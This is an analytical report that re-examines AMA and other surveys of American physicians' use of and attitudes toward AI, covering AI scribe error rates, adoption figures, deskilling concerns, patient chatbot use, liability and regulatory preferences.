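In Taylor and colleagues' study of a 2024 pilot at UC Davis Health in California, doctors rated 356 AI-drafted visit notes, mostly within hours of the visit. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. Most errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that could have done serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Doctors made no changes to 15% of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data.

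Fox and colleagues found important errors in about a quarter of notes, even after excluding invented names and dates that a patient record would have supplied. They used two AI models as judges and a different test of importance, so their result does not contradict the 5.3%. The two studies found similar rates for omissions alone, at 15% and 18% of notes.

After the doctor signs the note, it goes into the EHR, where other clinicians and billing staff rely on it. The vendor or health system may also keep the recording, transcript and earlier drafts, and these could become evidence in a lawsuit.

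### Why the survey can't count scribe users

The AMA's survey can't show how many doctors use an AI scribe, because its answer options list the documents AI helps produce rather than the software used. Doctors who use a scribe could tick different options depending on what theirs does.

| What the scribe does | Answer the doctor might tick |
|---|---|
| Writes up a new patient's history and examination | Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes |
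| Suggests billing codes for the visit | Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes |
| Writes up a returning patient's progress | Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes |
| Drafts instructions for the patient to take home | Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes |

The percentages can't be added together, because a doctor who uses one scribe for both kinds of document may have ticked both answers. The share of doctors who use AI for at least one of them is between 30%, if everyone who ticked the 28% answer also ticked the 30% one, and 58%, if no one ticked both. Adding the 28% for chart summaries would give 86%, but only 72% of doctors named any use at all.

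If every AI scribe user ticked at least one of the two answers, at most 58% of respondents use a scribe. The survey gives no useful lower limit, because a doctor who uses a chatbot to tidy up rough notes, or whose billing software suggests codes, would tick the same boxes without ever having recorded a visit.

### What doctors expected to use by the end of 2026

The AMA also asked doctors when they expected to start using each kind of AI, and published the ten uses with the highest expected uptake by the end of 2026. Research summaries ranked first at 70%, which looks like a large jump from 39%. Today's Hospitalist reported the 70% as the share of all respondents who expected to be using AI for this by the end of the year.

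But the two percentages describe different groups. The AMA asked doctors about timing only for uses they had rated at least 3 out of 5 for relevance to their practice, so a psychiatrist who saw no use for AI translation, for example, would not be counted in the translation figure. The totals also include doctors who were already using the tool. The AMA gives a single count of 1,040 respondents for all ten uses, although the number who found each one relevant must have varied.

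Multiplying these figures by the share of doctors who found each use relevant converts them into shares of all doctors. The AMA hasn't published that share for 2026, but its *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) reports it for 2024. The last column below shows what share of all doctors the expectations would represent if relevance had not changed since then.

| Use of AI | Using or expecting to by end of 2026, among doctors who found it relevant | Found it relevant in 2024 | Rough share of all doctors |
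|---|---|---|---|
| Research summaries | 70% | 65% | 46% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 65% | 72% | 47% |
| Chart summaries | 64% | 69% | 44% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 61% | 80% | 49% |
| Translation | 57% | 69% | 39% |
| Draft replies to patients | 50% | 57% | 29% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 45% | 54% | 24% |
| Insurance pre-authorization | 43% | 71% | 31% |
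| Prediction of health risks and outcomes | 41% | 57% | 23% |
| Health advice given directly to patients | 40% | 56% | 22% |

Some figures in the last column are probably too low, since more doctors may find these tools relevant now, but the column shows how much the results depend on which doctors are counted. Research summaries no longer lead, because more doctors found visit documentation relevant, and the expected growth in the use of research summaries is about seven points instead of 31.

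Doctors' earlier expectations were mostly too high. The AMA also asked about timing in the fall of 2024, and evidently put the question only to doctors who found a use relevant. That year, 46% said they used surgical simulation or expected to within a year, though only 31% of respondents had called it relevant. Multiplying the same two percentages for translation gives an expected share of 39% of all doctors. About 14 months later, 18% were using it. For visit documentation, the expected share was 44% and the actual share was 28%. Of the seven leading uses, only research summaries reached the expected share, with 39% against an expected 36%.

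This check is rough because different doctors answered each round and the AMA doesn't say what rating counted as relevant in 2024. If the 2024 survey, like the 2026 one, also asked the timing question of doctors who considered a tool only moderately relevant, the expected shares would be higher and most of the shortfalls larger.

Physicians' use of AI has kept growing since the 2026 survey. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November on a new survey that found use had surged during the year, with many doctors using AI to review medical literature and make clinical decisions. This fits the expectation that research summaries would spread, but it doesn't show whether their use reached 70% among doctors who find them relevant.

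### Enthusiasm for documentation tools

The AMA reports that 57% to 58% of physicians were enthusiastic about using AI for visit documentation and chart summaries, but only 28% had brought these uses into their practice. It interprets the gap as "broad readiness to adopt these applications as they become more feasible".

Doctors' enthusiasm for AI tools in 2024 was a poor guide to which would spread faster. That year, 59% were enthusiastic about AI for visit documentation and 21% used it, but use rose just seven points by early 2026. Only 43% were enthusiastic about research summaries, yet their use rose 26 points. Ease of access may have mattered more, since a doctor can look up research on her own phone, while an employer usually has to buy a tool that writes notes into the EHR and connect it.

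## The benefits and harms physicians expect

Doctors' opinion of AI has improved since 2023, but more slowly than their use of it has grown. In every round of the survey, the AMA asked how much of an advantage AI tools give doctors in caring for patients, and whether doctors were excited or concerned about the prospect of more AI in their professional lives.

| Share of respondents | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
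|---|---|---|---|
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 25% | 23% |

The 23% is what remains after subtracting the AMA's two published 2026 figures from 100%. In the first row, the figures for the first two rounds are 65% and 69%, but the AMA's February 2025 report gave them as 63% and 68%. The AMA has not explained the change. The rise since 2023 is more than ten points with either 2023 figure.

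Between the fall of 2024 and early 2026, the share of doctors who reported using AI rose by 24 percentage points. The share who were more excited than concerned about it rose by only two points, within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Growing excitement therefore explains little of the growth in use.

In its press release, the AMA described the 76% as physicians who believe AI "improves their ability to care for patients". That figure includes physicians who saw "some" advantage as well as those who saw a "definite" one, so some of them may think AI improves that ability only a little. In 2024, 40% saw some advantage and 28% saw a definite one. The AMA has not published the split for 2026.

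Some of these answers also came from physicians who did not report using AI. In 2023, 65% of respondents saw an advantage in AI but only 38% named a use, so at least a quarter of respondents saw an advantage in tools they did not report using. By 2026, 76% saw an advantage and 72% named a use, so most of the favorable answers could have come from users. The AMA could show how many did by publishing users' and non-users' opinions separately.

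The 40% who said they were equally excited and concerned may include doctors who feel little either way. The three published answers add up to 100%, and none of them is for indifference, so an indifferent doctor would probably have picked the middle one. The AMA wrote in its press release that these 40% cited privacy and the relationship with patients as their top concerns, but those concerns come from a separate question put to everyone, and the AMA has not shown how the 40% answered it.

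### Expected effects on doctors' work

In that separate question, physicians rated how AI would affect particular parts of medicine, on a five-point scale from very harmful to very helpful. The 2026 percentages in this table come from Fierce Healthcare's *Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*.

| Share expecting AI to help with | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work efficiency | 69% | 75% | 78% |
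| Diagnostic ability | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| Cognitive overload | 40% | 48% | 64% |
| The patient-physician relationship | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Patient privacy | 15% | 15% | 13% |

Expectations that AI would relieve cognitive overload, meaning more information and decisions than a person can comfortably handle, rose by far the most. The use of AI to summarize research and charts spread quickly over the same period. Both uses are meant to reduce reading, so some doctors may have been reporting relief they had already felt, but the survey had no question about what they based their answers on.

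In the survey, 74% of doctors expect AI to help with diagnosis, about the same share as in 2023, but only 17% use it for assistive diagnosis. More may have relevant experience, because research summaries can also help a doctor reach a diagnosis. Even so, the 74% figure is mostly a forecast, not evidence that doctors diagnose more accurately with AI.

Doctors were about evenly divided in 2026 on how AI will affect the patient-physician relationship, with 38% expecting it to help and 34% expecting harm. The AMA called this net positive, but with 1,603 responses, the four-point gap is about the same size as its margin of error. Becker's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* listed the relationship as one of two areas that doctors said AI would damage, which is wrong on the published figures.

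Fewer doctors expect harm now than in 2023, when 39% saw AI as potentially harmful to their relationship with patients, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AMA Survey Reveals Physicians’ Sentiments on Healthcare AI*. But the share expecting help rose by ten points in 2024 and then fell by six, more than sampling error would explain. The AMA's report does not mention the fall, and the survey didn't ask doctors for their reasons. The fall might partly reflect the decision to count unfinished questionnaires in 2026, or doctors might have seen something they disliked. An AI scribe can free a doctor to look at the patient instead of the keyboard, but patients may also arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis and want to argue for it.

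### Patient privacy

On patient privacy, 41% of doctors expected AI to do harm and 13% expected it to help. The AMA calls this the only area where more doctors expect harm than help, but its 2026 chart covers ten factors, and it asked about 20 in 2024. The chart leaves out health equity, which had the lowest score in 2024 apart from privacy, with 33% of doctors expecting AI to help. The AMA lists equity among the subjects of the 2026 questionnaire but doesn't give the result.

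The wording of the question probably exaggerates the contrast between privacy and everything else. AI can make work faster, but it is hard to see how it would make a medical record more private. A doctor who is satisfied with a tool's safeguards would naturally answer that AI neither helps nor harms privacy, and about 46% gave that answer. The share expecting harm is more informative. It was 41%, the same as in 2023, so the spread of AI through medicine seems not to have changed how common this worry is.

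About 71% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools that their institution does not provide or sponsor, compared with 42% for tools that it does. A hospital that buys an AI tool can sign a contract governing what the vendor may do with patients' data, but there may be no such agreement when a doctor pastes a patient's history into a chatbot on her own phone, and the hospital may never know that she did it.

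These figures describe how worried doctors are. The survey did not count breaches, and a doctor would often have no way of finding out about one.

### Burnout

The AMA bases its claims about burnout on two survey questions. In the one about AI's effects, 13% of doctors expected AI to worsen stress and burnout. The share expecting it to help rose from 44% in 2023 to 54% in 2024, but the AMA did not report the 2026 figure.

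In the other question, the AMA asked doctors how, if at all, AI "could affect physician wellbeing and burnout", and let them choose several answers. Of the 1,262 who responded, 73% chose less administrative work through automation and 70% chose "offloading or replacing some clinical tasks". The AMA presents both as ways doctors expect AI to improve their wellbeing.

That is a safe reading of the 73%. Doctors have long complained about paperwork, and in 2024, 57% of them named relief from administrative burdens as the biggest opportunity for AI, far ahead of any other answer. The 70% is harder to interpret. The AMA asked how AI could affect wellbeing, for better or worse, so a doctor who dreads software taking over part of her job could also have ticked "replacing some clinical tasks". There are probably few such doctors, since only 13% expect AI to worsen stress and burnout. The AMA hasn't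 published the other options, which might have included harmful ones.

Both percentages also reflect what physicians think AI *could* do. A doctor can believe both that automation could ease burnout and that her employer will use the time saved to book more patients. Only studies that track burnout before and after doctors get the tools can show whether burnout falls.

### Loss of skills

In its 2026 survey, the AMA added a question about skill loss, which occurs when clinicians lose abilities, or fail to develop them, because they rely on AI. Doctors rated their concern for three groups on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

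| Concerned about loss of skills in | Very (5) | Somewhat (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 46% | 24% | 70% |
| Colleagues | 19% | 21% | 40% |
| Themselves | 12% | 16% | 28% |

The AMA's press release says that 88% of doctors are "concerned about potential skill loss". The report says this includes doctors who are only "mildly" concerned, but doesn't explain which scores count as mild or how the AMA combined the three groups. If the 88% means some concern about at least one group, mild concern adds at most 18 points, since 70% were somewhat or very concerned about trainees alone. Fewer than three in ten doctors report more than mild concern about their own skills, so the bigger problem is that a reader could easily take the 88% to mean that doctors fear losing their own.

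The AMA also wrote in its press release that the concern was found "particularly among those with 10 years or less in practice". The supporting figures in the report are much lower than 88% because they cover only doctors' concern about their own skills. Some 35% of doctors with under ten years in practice were somewhat or very concerned for themselves, compared with 21% of those with over 30 years. Primary care doctors were also more worried (34%) than medical specialists (25%) or surgeons (24%).

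#### Why doctors worry more about others

Psychologists have often found that people rate their own risks as lower than other people's, a tendency called comparative optimism. *Do unbiased people act more rationally?*, a study of attitudes to vaccination, gives heart disease, divorce and railway accidents as examples of things people think are more likely to happen to their peers.

Doctors have judged their own independence in a similar way. *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* reviewed 15 studies of visits from drug company salespeople. In all of them, physicians almost always believed that the visits could influence their colleagues' prescribing but not their own. Doctors may judge reliance on AI the same way, because a doctor who checks an AI answer knows that she checked it but can only guess whether her colleagues check theirs.

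Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, questioned whether comparative optimism is a real bias, arguing that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern through statistical artifacts. For example, if a few people have a very high risk of something, they raise the average, and most people can truthfully say their own risk is below it. After controlling for such artifacts in five studies, Harris and colleagues found no evidence of optimism.

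The AMA's question about colleagues gives a rough way to separate bias from real differences. Doctors are each other's colleagues, so if the respondents were typical and judged accurately, one might expect them to be about as worried for their colleagues as for themselves. They were 12 points more worried for their colleagues, and this is the part of the gap that comparative optimism could most plausibly explain.

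Even those 12 points may not mean that doctors think they are less at risk than their colleagues, because "yourself" is one person and "your colleagues" may be dozens. Suppose every doctor had a 5% chance of losing important skills to AI. In a practice of 26, the median size in the survey, the chance that at least one of a doctor's 25 colleagues would lose them is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. A doctor could reasonably worry about that 72% chance and worry little about her own 5% chance.

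The other 30 points of the gap are between colleagues and trainees, who face obviously different risks. Experienced doctors learned to take a history and work through a diagnosis before these tools existed. Trainees could fail to develop essential skills, which *Deskilling dilemma* calls "never-skilling." A doctor whose skills have weakened somewhat might regain them with practice, but one who never learned a skill has less to recover and may not notice that it is missing.

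Medical teachers describe habits that could lead to this. Youngjin Cho teaches biochemistry and immunology to medical students in Georgia. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), Cho says that students with a question in class now go straight to Google's AI summary, ChatGPT or OpenEvidence. Cho finds OpenEvidence's summaries pretty good, but worries that students who rely on them won't learn to find and judge information for themselves.

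Rachael Bedard, a physician who teaches students and residents, holds both of the views that dominate the AMA's results. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), Bedard admits to using AI in practice all the time and is confident of having mastered a doctor's work, but worries about how the same tools affect trainees.

Newer doctors worry more about themselves than veterans do, which also suggests that the answers reflect more than bias. A tendency to think oneself safer than others wouldn't by itself explain that difference. Newer doctors have had less time to build skills without AI and have longer careers in which to lose them. They may also use AI more, though the AMA hasn't published use by career stage. It also gives no separate results for residents or students, so we can't tell from the survey whether trainees share their teachers' worry.

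#### What other surveys asked, and what researchers have measured

When surveys don't specify whose skills are at risk, the share of doctors who are concerned is closer to the AMA's figure for trainees than to its figure for doctors themselves. Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical information software, found in its *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) that 77% of doctors were concerned about "deskilling". *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports an international survey of fewer than 120 specialists who treat lung disease with instruments passed into the airways. Of these specialists, 73% were concerned about loss of procedural skill from routine use of AI, and 83% thought AI could make it harder to build skills during training.

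Physicians' concern about deskilling in general is easy to mistake for fear of losing their own skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported that 77% of physicians surveyed by Wolters Kluwer were worried about "losing their skills". But Wolters Kluwer also asked patients about deskilling, and 68% were concerned. Patients have no clinical skills to lose, so the question must have been about clinicians in general. When the AMA asked physicians about their own skills, 28% were concerned.

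None of these surveys tested anyone's skills. According to the AAMC article, there is little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread skill loss, although in one Polish study, which Lenharo also describes, doctors who had begun using AI found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. Those doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so the best-known measurement of skill loss comes from experienced specialists, while doctors worry most about trainees.

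### Patients who use AI

The 2026 survey was the first in the series to ask doctors about their patients' use of AI, and 1,180 answered. About 30% believed that most of their patients were probably using it. 8% said that most of their patients had told them about it, and 29% said no patient had ever mentioned it.

The AMA concluded that there is "substantial unreported activity". This is probably true, but the estimate of how many patients use AI is the doctors' guess. The AMA didn't survey patients, and it is unclear how doctors would know about use that patients don't mention. The results also don't show that patients are hiding their use. Patients may not have thought it worth mentioning, or the doctor may not have asked.

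Wolters Kluwer did ask patients, and 42% said they frequently or very frequently bring AI-generated information to medical appointments. In the same survey, 60% of doctors and nurses said patients do this that often. Both figures suggest far more openness than the AMA's 8%, but "frequently" is a much easier standard to meet than "most patients". A doctor who sees 20 people a day and hears about ChatGPT from three of them could truthfully call that frequent, though three is well short of most. The Wolters Kluwer patients were also keen users of AI, with 81% using it at least once a week.

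About 70% of doctors in the AMA's survey said that patients' use of general chatbots for health information or decisions was positive or had no impact. The AMA did not publish how many chose each answer, so the share who considered it positive could be anywhere up to 70%.

Doctors were more particular about specific tasks. The AMA listed nine and asked how much they wanted their patients to use AI for each.

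| Task | Never | Never or rarely | Sometimes or definitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting pathology results | 26% | 49% | 31% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 25% | 46% | 31% |
| Second opinions on diagnosis or treatment | 22% | 40% | 37% |
| Interpreting laboratory results | 21% | 37% | 43% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 21% | 35% | 40% |
| Personalized questions about their own health | 14% | 24% | 55% |
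| Reviewing the note from their last visit | 10% | 22% | 50% |
| Questions about medications and side effects | 9% | 17% | 68% |
| General health questions | 8% | 15% | 64% |

The remaining doctors had no strong feelings.

The AMA overstated the opposition in its report's executive summary, where it wrote that nearly half of doctors would "never" want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. In the report's table, about a quarter said never. The figures near half, 46% and 49%, include those who said "rarely", as the AMA states correctly later in the report.

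The press release went further, describing nearly half of doctors as "strongly" opposed, and O'Reilly repeated this in the AMA's own news article. But a doctor who answered "rarely" presumably accepts that such use is sometimes fine. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* opened by saying that nearly half were strongly opposed, then two paragraphs later gave the 46% and 49% who said "never or rarely". It added that the opposition was to patients using AI without a physician's involvement, a condition that is not in the AMA's question.

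The AMA also wrote that most physicians are wary of patients using AI for tasks that require clinical judgment. But no task on the list had a majority answering "never" or "rarely". For lab results and new symptoms, which surely require judgment, more physicians welcomed the use of AI than rejected it. The AMA's description is accurate only if physicians with no strong feelings count as wary, which would make 57% to 69% of physicians wary of each of the first five tasks in the table.

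Doctors were happiest for patients to use chatbots to look up facts that apply to many people, such as a drug's side effects, and least happy for them to interpret findings about their own bodies. Pathology reports may come last because patients often learn from them that they have cancer, and a chatbot that misread one could needlessly frighten or falsely reassure a patient. Wrong answers about medications can also do serious harm. The survey recorded doctors' preferences and provides no evidence on how accurate chatbots are at each task.

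Patients' use of AI only partly matches these preferences. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 54% of patients used AI to research side effects, the use doctors most welcome. But 44% used it to learn more about their symptoms, and about four in ten used it, or would consider using it, to interpret test results.

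## What physicians want in place before they use more AI

The AMA also asked doctors what would make them adopt AI tools. They rated 21 attributes from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important), and 88% gave a 4 or 5 to having a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. Assurance of data privacy from their own practice or hospital and their EHR vendor got a 4 or 5 from 86%. The AMA lists three more top requirements without giving percentages: a channel for feedback when problems arise, coverage by the doctor's standard malpractice insurance, and smooth integration with the EHR.

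Other people's opinions mattered less. A recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty was important to 48% of doctors, and use by other physicians they know was important to 44%, both within two points of 2023. TechTarget printed lower figures for the leading attributes, 70% for privacy and 66% for validation, because it counted only doctors who rated them 5 for importance. Validation ranks first when ratings of 4 are included.

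### When nearly everything is important

A majority of doctors rated 19 of the 21 attributes important. This is weak evidence of their priorities, because doctors could rate one attribute important without giving up another. In 2024, 84% wanted proper training in the AI tools they use and 76% wanted tools intuitive enough to need no special training, so at least 60% must have rated both important. A hospital that could afford only a training program or a simpler tool could not tell from these ratings which one to buy.

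The order at the top can also change a lot when opinions change only a little. In 2024 the feedback channel led with 88%, and validation tied for seventh with 82%. Validation then rose six points to take first place in 2026, a modest change, though more than sampling error would explain. Privacy rose by one point.

The survey doesn't define a "trusted entity", which could be a regulator, a specialty society or a hospital. The AMA's 2024 results show no clear preference among these. That year, 69% of doctors found it useful to know a tool's regulatory status, and 68% to know that their specialty society had evaluated it. A larger share, 80%, found a simple list of the tool's main features useful.

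The 2026 survey let doctors pick only two resources that would most help them evaluate or introduce an AI tool. Clinical evidence came first, as it had in 2024, but only 33% picked it. A step-by-step guide followed at 25%, then access to experts or to practices that had succeeded with AI at 24%. Other doctors' experience may therefore matter more than the 44% suggests.

The AMA asked those who had picked clinical evidence what kind they look for, again allowing two choices. Half chose peer-reviewed literature, 40% chose U.S. clinical trials and 24% chose openness about physicians' role in developing the product. The half who chose peer-reviewed literature, which the AMA calls the "gold-standard", are about 211 doctors, or 17% of the 1,262 who answered the question about resources.

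Cost hardly appears in the published 2026 results, though it may be what most often stops a practice from buying a tool. Lozovatsky's slides include a question about the main barriers to digital health tools, a broader category than AI. High implementation costs were the most common answer at 63%, followed by integration problems at 51%. Data privacy and security was chosen by 37%, and insufficient evidence of effectiveness by 29%.

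### The ranking of regulatory actions

In one question, 1,419 doctors ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. This is a better guide to their priorities because ranking one action higher means ranking another lower. Random answers would give each action an average rank of about 4.0.

The 2024 survey had a similar question with five actions, so random answers would give each action an average rank of 3.0. The 2024 averages below are calculated from the share of doctors who placed each action at each rank.

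| Regulatory action | Average rank in 2026 (of 7) | Average rank in 2024 (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 | not an option |
| Monitoring of tools after release, with reports of harm and audits | 3.4 | not an option |
| More oversight of AI medical devices by bodies such as the FDA | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Rules on insurers' use of AI to decide whether care is necessary | 4.4 | 3.4 |
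| Rules on patients' consent to the use of AI | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Rules on telling patients that AI is in use | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Doctors ranked liability frameworks highest overall, and 31% put them first, compared with the 14% expected from random answers. The other 69% gave them an average rank of about 3.9, better than the 4.5 expected if they had chosen randomly among the remaining ranks, so the lead doesn't come only from the doctors who put them first. The difference between the two lowest-ranked actions is too small to be meaningful.

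Three of the seven actions are forms of oversight, so doctors who favor oversight split their support among them. Up to 69% of doctors could have put one of those three first. The result therefore doesn't show that doctors want liability rules more than oversight.

Among the five actions listed in both the 2024 and 2026 surveys, the two kinds of oversight still lead. *How to ease physician concerns about health AI* (Henry, 2025) reported that 47% of doctors put oversight of AI medical devices first in 2024, but neither of the top two actions of 2026 was on the 2024 list. The results therefore don't show that doctors' priorities have moved from oversight to liability. The clearest change is that telling patients about AI fell from third of the five to last.

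Rules for insurers came fourth on average among the actions doctors ranked in 2024, and 41% of doctors ranked them last. They looked like the second most popular action in Henry's article because it gave only first-place votes, of which they received 18%.

The ranking lists medical devices separately from other tools because the FDA oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a device, which excludes much of the AI in health care. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the agency is considering a new framework for AI devices. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

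### Who answers for an error in a signed note

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The doctor's AI scribe leaves the drug out of the draft note, and the doctor signs without noticing. Two weeks later a colleague relies on the note and prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, and the patient has a serious bleed.

Healthcare Dive reported that there are no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though lawsuits take a long time to surface. A lawyer for a patient who sued would have to rely on general malpractice rules, which differ somewhat between states.

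The doctor who signed the note is the most obvious person to sue. The patient would have to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused her an injury. The duty and the injury are plain. To decide whether the doctor fell short, a court would ask what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and an expert witness could easily say that competent doctors read a note before they sign it. Blaming the AI scribe would probably not help. Law360 reported that guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, holds doctors responsible even if an employer supplied the AI.

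The doctor's best defense may be to dispute causation, because the colleague could have asked the patient what she was taking or checked the medication list in the EHR. The patient might sue the colleague too, and a jury could divide the blame.

The hospital would probably be liable for either doctor's negligence if it employs them. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented them to patients as its own. The patient could also argue that the hospital was careless in choosing the scribe, though courts have barely tested that theory for AI.

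The scribe's developer would be the hardest to hold responsible. A careful manufacturer can still be liable for a defective product, but courts have mostly been reluctant to treat medical software as a product because it only advises the doctor, who makes the decision. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. A scribe company could make the same argument about any draft that a doctor still has to sign.

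Contracts can also shift the cost between parties long before a case reaches court (Medical Economics, 2025). A hospital may have agreed to cover the vendor's losses, and an AMA framework targets such clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

The law may be shifting more responsibility for AI onto both developers and clinicians. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Shryock (2026) reported that state laws and medical boards increasingly hold clinicians ultimately accountable for accepting or rejecting AI's recommendations.

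#### Clear rules or kinder ones

*Response to Sun and Colleagues* (2025) argues that AI creates no ambiguity about who is responsible for a signed note, because clinicians are responsible for the documents they approve, however they produced them. If that is right, many doctors who ranked "clear liability frameworks" first may have wanted more favorable rules rather than clearer ones. In 2024, 82% of doctors said it was important that they not be held liable for the errors of AI models, and the AMA has since called for laws to protect them. The ranking question didn't specify whom the frameworks should protect.

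The case for shifting some of the liability is that doctors can't always catch the errors. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that current law concentrates liability on clinicians and shields developers from responsibility for failures that clinicians have little ability to detect. The argument is more persuasive for a diagnostic system with hidden reasoning than for a scribe, because the doctor in the example heard the patient mention warfarin.

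But even a doctor who was in the room needs time to check the draft. Taylor and colleagues found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of drafts. At that rate, a doctor with 20 visits a day would have to catch about one a day. A physician quoted in the AMA's *Using health AI in the exam room* thought that reviewing a day's notes may take 15 minutes, or 45 seconds a note for 20 visits. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (2026) collected online comments, and one commenter complained that paying clinicians for productivity discourages proofreading.

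An AI error in a medical note can hurt a doctor in court even if it harms no patient. *The hidden liability of ambient AI*, published by Becker's ASC, quotes a doctor who imagines a lawyer asking why a signed note says "427 years". If the doctor answers that AI wrote it, the lawyer can ask what else in the note is untrue.

Fear of liability can also make doctors and hospitals too cautious. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, points out that older software for supporting clinical decisions has helped prevent injuries and malpractice claims, so refusing new tools could eventually count as harmful too.

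### Privacy and the employer's approval

Doctors want a privacy assurance from their own institution, which fits their greater concern about tools from elsewhere (71%, compared with 42% for the institution's own). The difference has a legal basis, because HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally requires a company that handles patients' records for a hospital or practice to sign a business associate agreement, which binds it to protect those records. In online discussions studied in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026), one contributor warned colleagues that a scribe is not compliant unless their employer has reviewed it and put such agreements in place.

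An employer's approval evidently doesn't reassure many doctors, since 42% are still worried. The rule also matters less for uses that don't disclose patient records, such as asking a chatbot about a drug's side effects without mentioning a patient.

### Training

About 73% of doctors had received some training in AI, most often from their employer. This figure includes any amount of training from any of eight sources, such as medical school, professional societies and AI companies, so a doctor who had attended one short webinar would be included. Only 11% of those with any training had received "a lot" from any source, which is about 8% of all respondents.

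Some 92% of physicians wanted more training in AI. That is easy to agree to when the question doesn't mention how many hours it would take, and the AMA has an interest in the answer because it offers AI courses. Physicians' preferences for how they are taught are more informative. They could choose several formats, and 49% chose AI training as part of their EHR training, 46% wanted to learn on the job and 40% chose an online continuing education course. Only 14% wanted AI companies to teach them.

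The AMA added these questions in 2026, so there are no earlier figures to show whether training has kept up with use.

### A say in decisions

Most doctors want a say in which AI tools their practice adopts. In 2026, 55% wanted to be consulted before a decision, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for making the decision and carrying it out. The combined share was nearly the same as in 2023 (85%, compared with 86%), but the share wanting responsibility fell from 36% to 30%.

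Doctors' actual influence over technology in their practices fell between the first two rounds of the survey, in 2023 and 2024. The share with most of the influence or an equal say fell from 48% to 35%, and the share with none rose from 20% to 29%. The proportion of practice owners in the sample fell by only about two points, so a change in who answered probably explains little of the drop. The AMA asked about influence again in 2026, but its report leaves out the result.

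The 2024 figures suggest that the unmet demand is mainly for consultation. While 83% of physicians wanted at least to be consulted about AI, 71% had their opinion considered or had more influence over technology in general. About 31% wanted responsibility for AI decisions, and 35% already had at least an equal share of influence over technology in general. Some physicians with influence may not have wanted it, so these totals may not show how many lacked the influence they wanted.

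Many doctors would also accept a tool they hadn't chosen if they could turn it off. In 2024, 43% preferred that a practice turn AI on by default and let them opt out, and 30% preferred to choose once whether to use it. Another 19% only wanted to know when AI was in use, and 2% didn't need to know.

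## Other surveys of physicians' AI use

Several companies and a team of academic researchers also asked American doctors about AI around the time of the AMA's survey. Their estimates of the share of doctors who use AI at work range from 54% to 91%. They asked different groups of doctors different questions, and the wording alone explains much of that range.

### Doximity's surveys

Doximity, an online professional network whose members include more than 85% of American physicians, ran the survey closest in timing to the AMA's. Its *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) combines answers from 3,151 members in two rounds, the first in March and April 2025 and the second from November 2025 to January 2026. The share answering yes to "Are You Currently Using AI in Your Practice?" rose from 47% in the first round to 63% in the second.

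Doximity also gives an overall figure of 54%, but this averages two groups of doctors who answered about eight months apart, while use was rising fast. The second round's 63% is the figure to compare with the AMA's 72%. For the two rounds to average 54%, about 44% of the respondents, or roughly 1,400 doctors, must have answered in the second. The margin of error on the 16-point rise between rounds is then about 3.5 points. eMarketer's *63% of doctors use AI, but adoption drops with age* and a report by TechTarget both treated all 3,151 doctors as second-round respondents, which overstates the sample behind the 63%.

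The most prominent number in Doximity's report is 94%, the share of doctors who were using AI or interested in using it. Like the AMA's 81%, it includes doctors who did not report any use.

Doximity asked physicians who use AI how often they use it, a figure the AMA did not report for use at work. In the second round, 74% of these physicians used AI daily and 98% at least weekly, according to eMarketer. Since 63% of respondents used AI, about 47% of all respondents used it daily and about 62% at least weekly. The daily share in the spring of 2025 was about 30%.

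Two later Doximity surveys also measured how often doctors use AI. In August, Doximity (2026) announced in its annual report on physicians' pay that 66% of doctors used AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work. The announcement does not give that question's sample size or survey date. The report draws on nearly 23,000 doctors surveyed in 2025, so the 66% may also date from that year. In November, Vaidya reported, Doximity found that more than half of physicians use AI daily.

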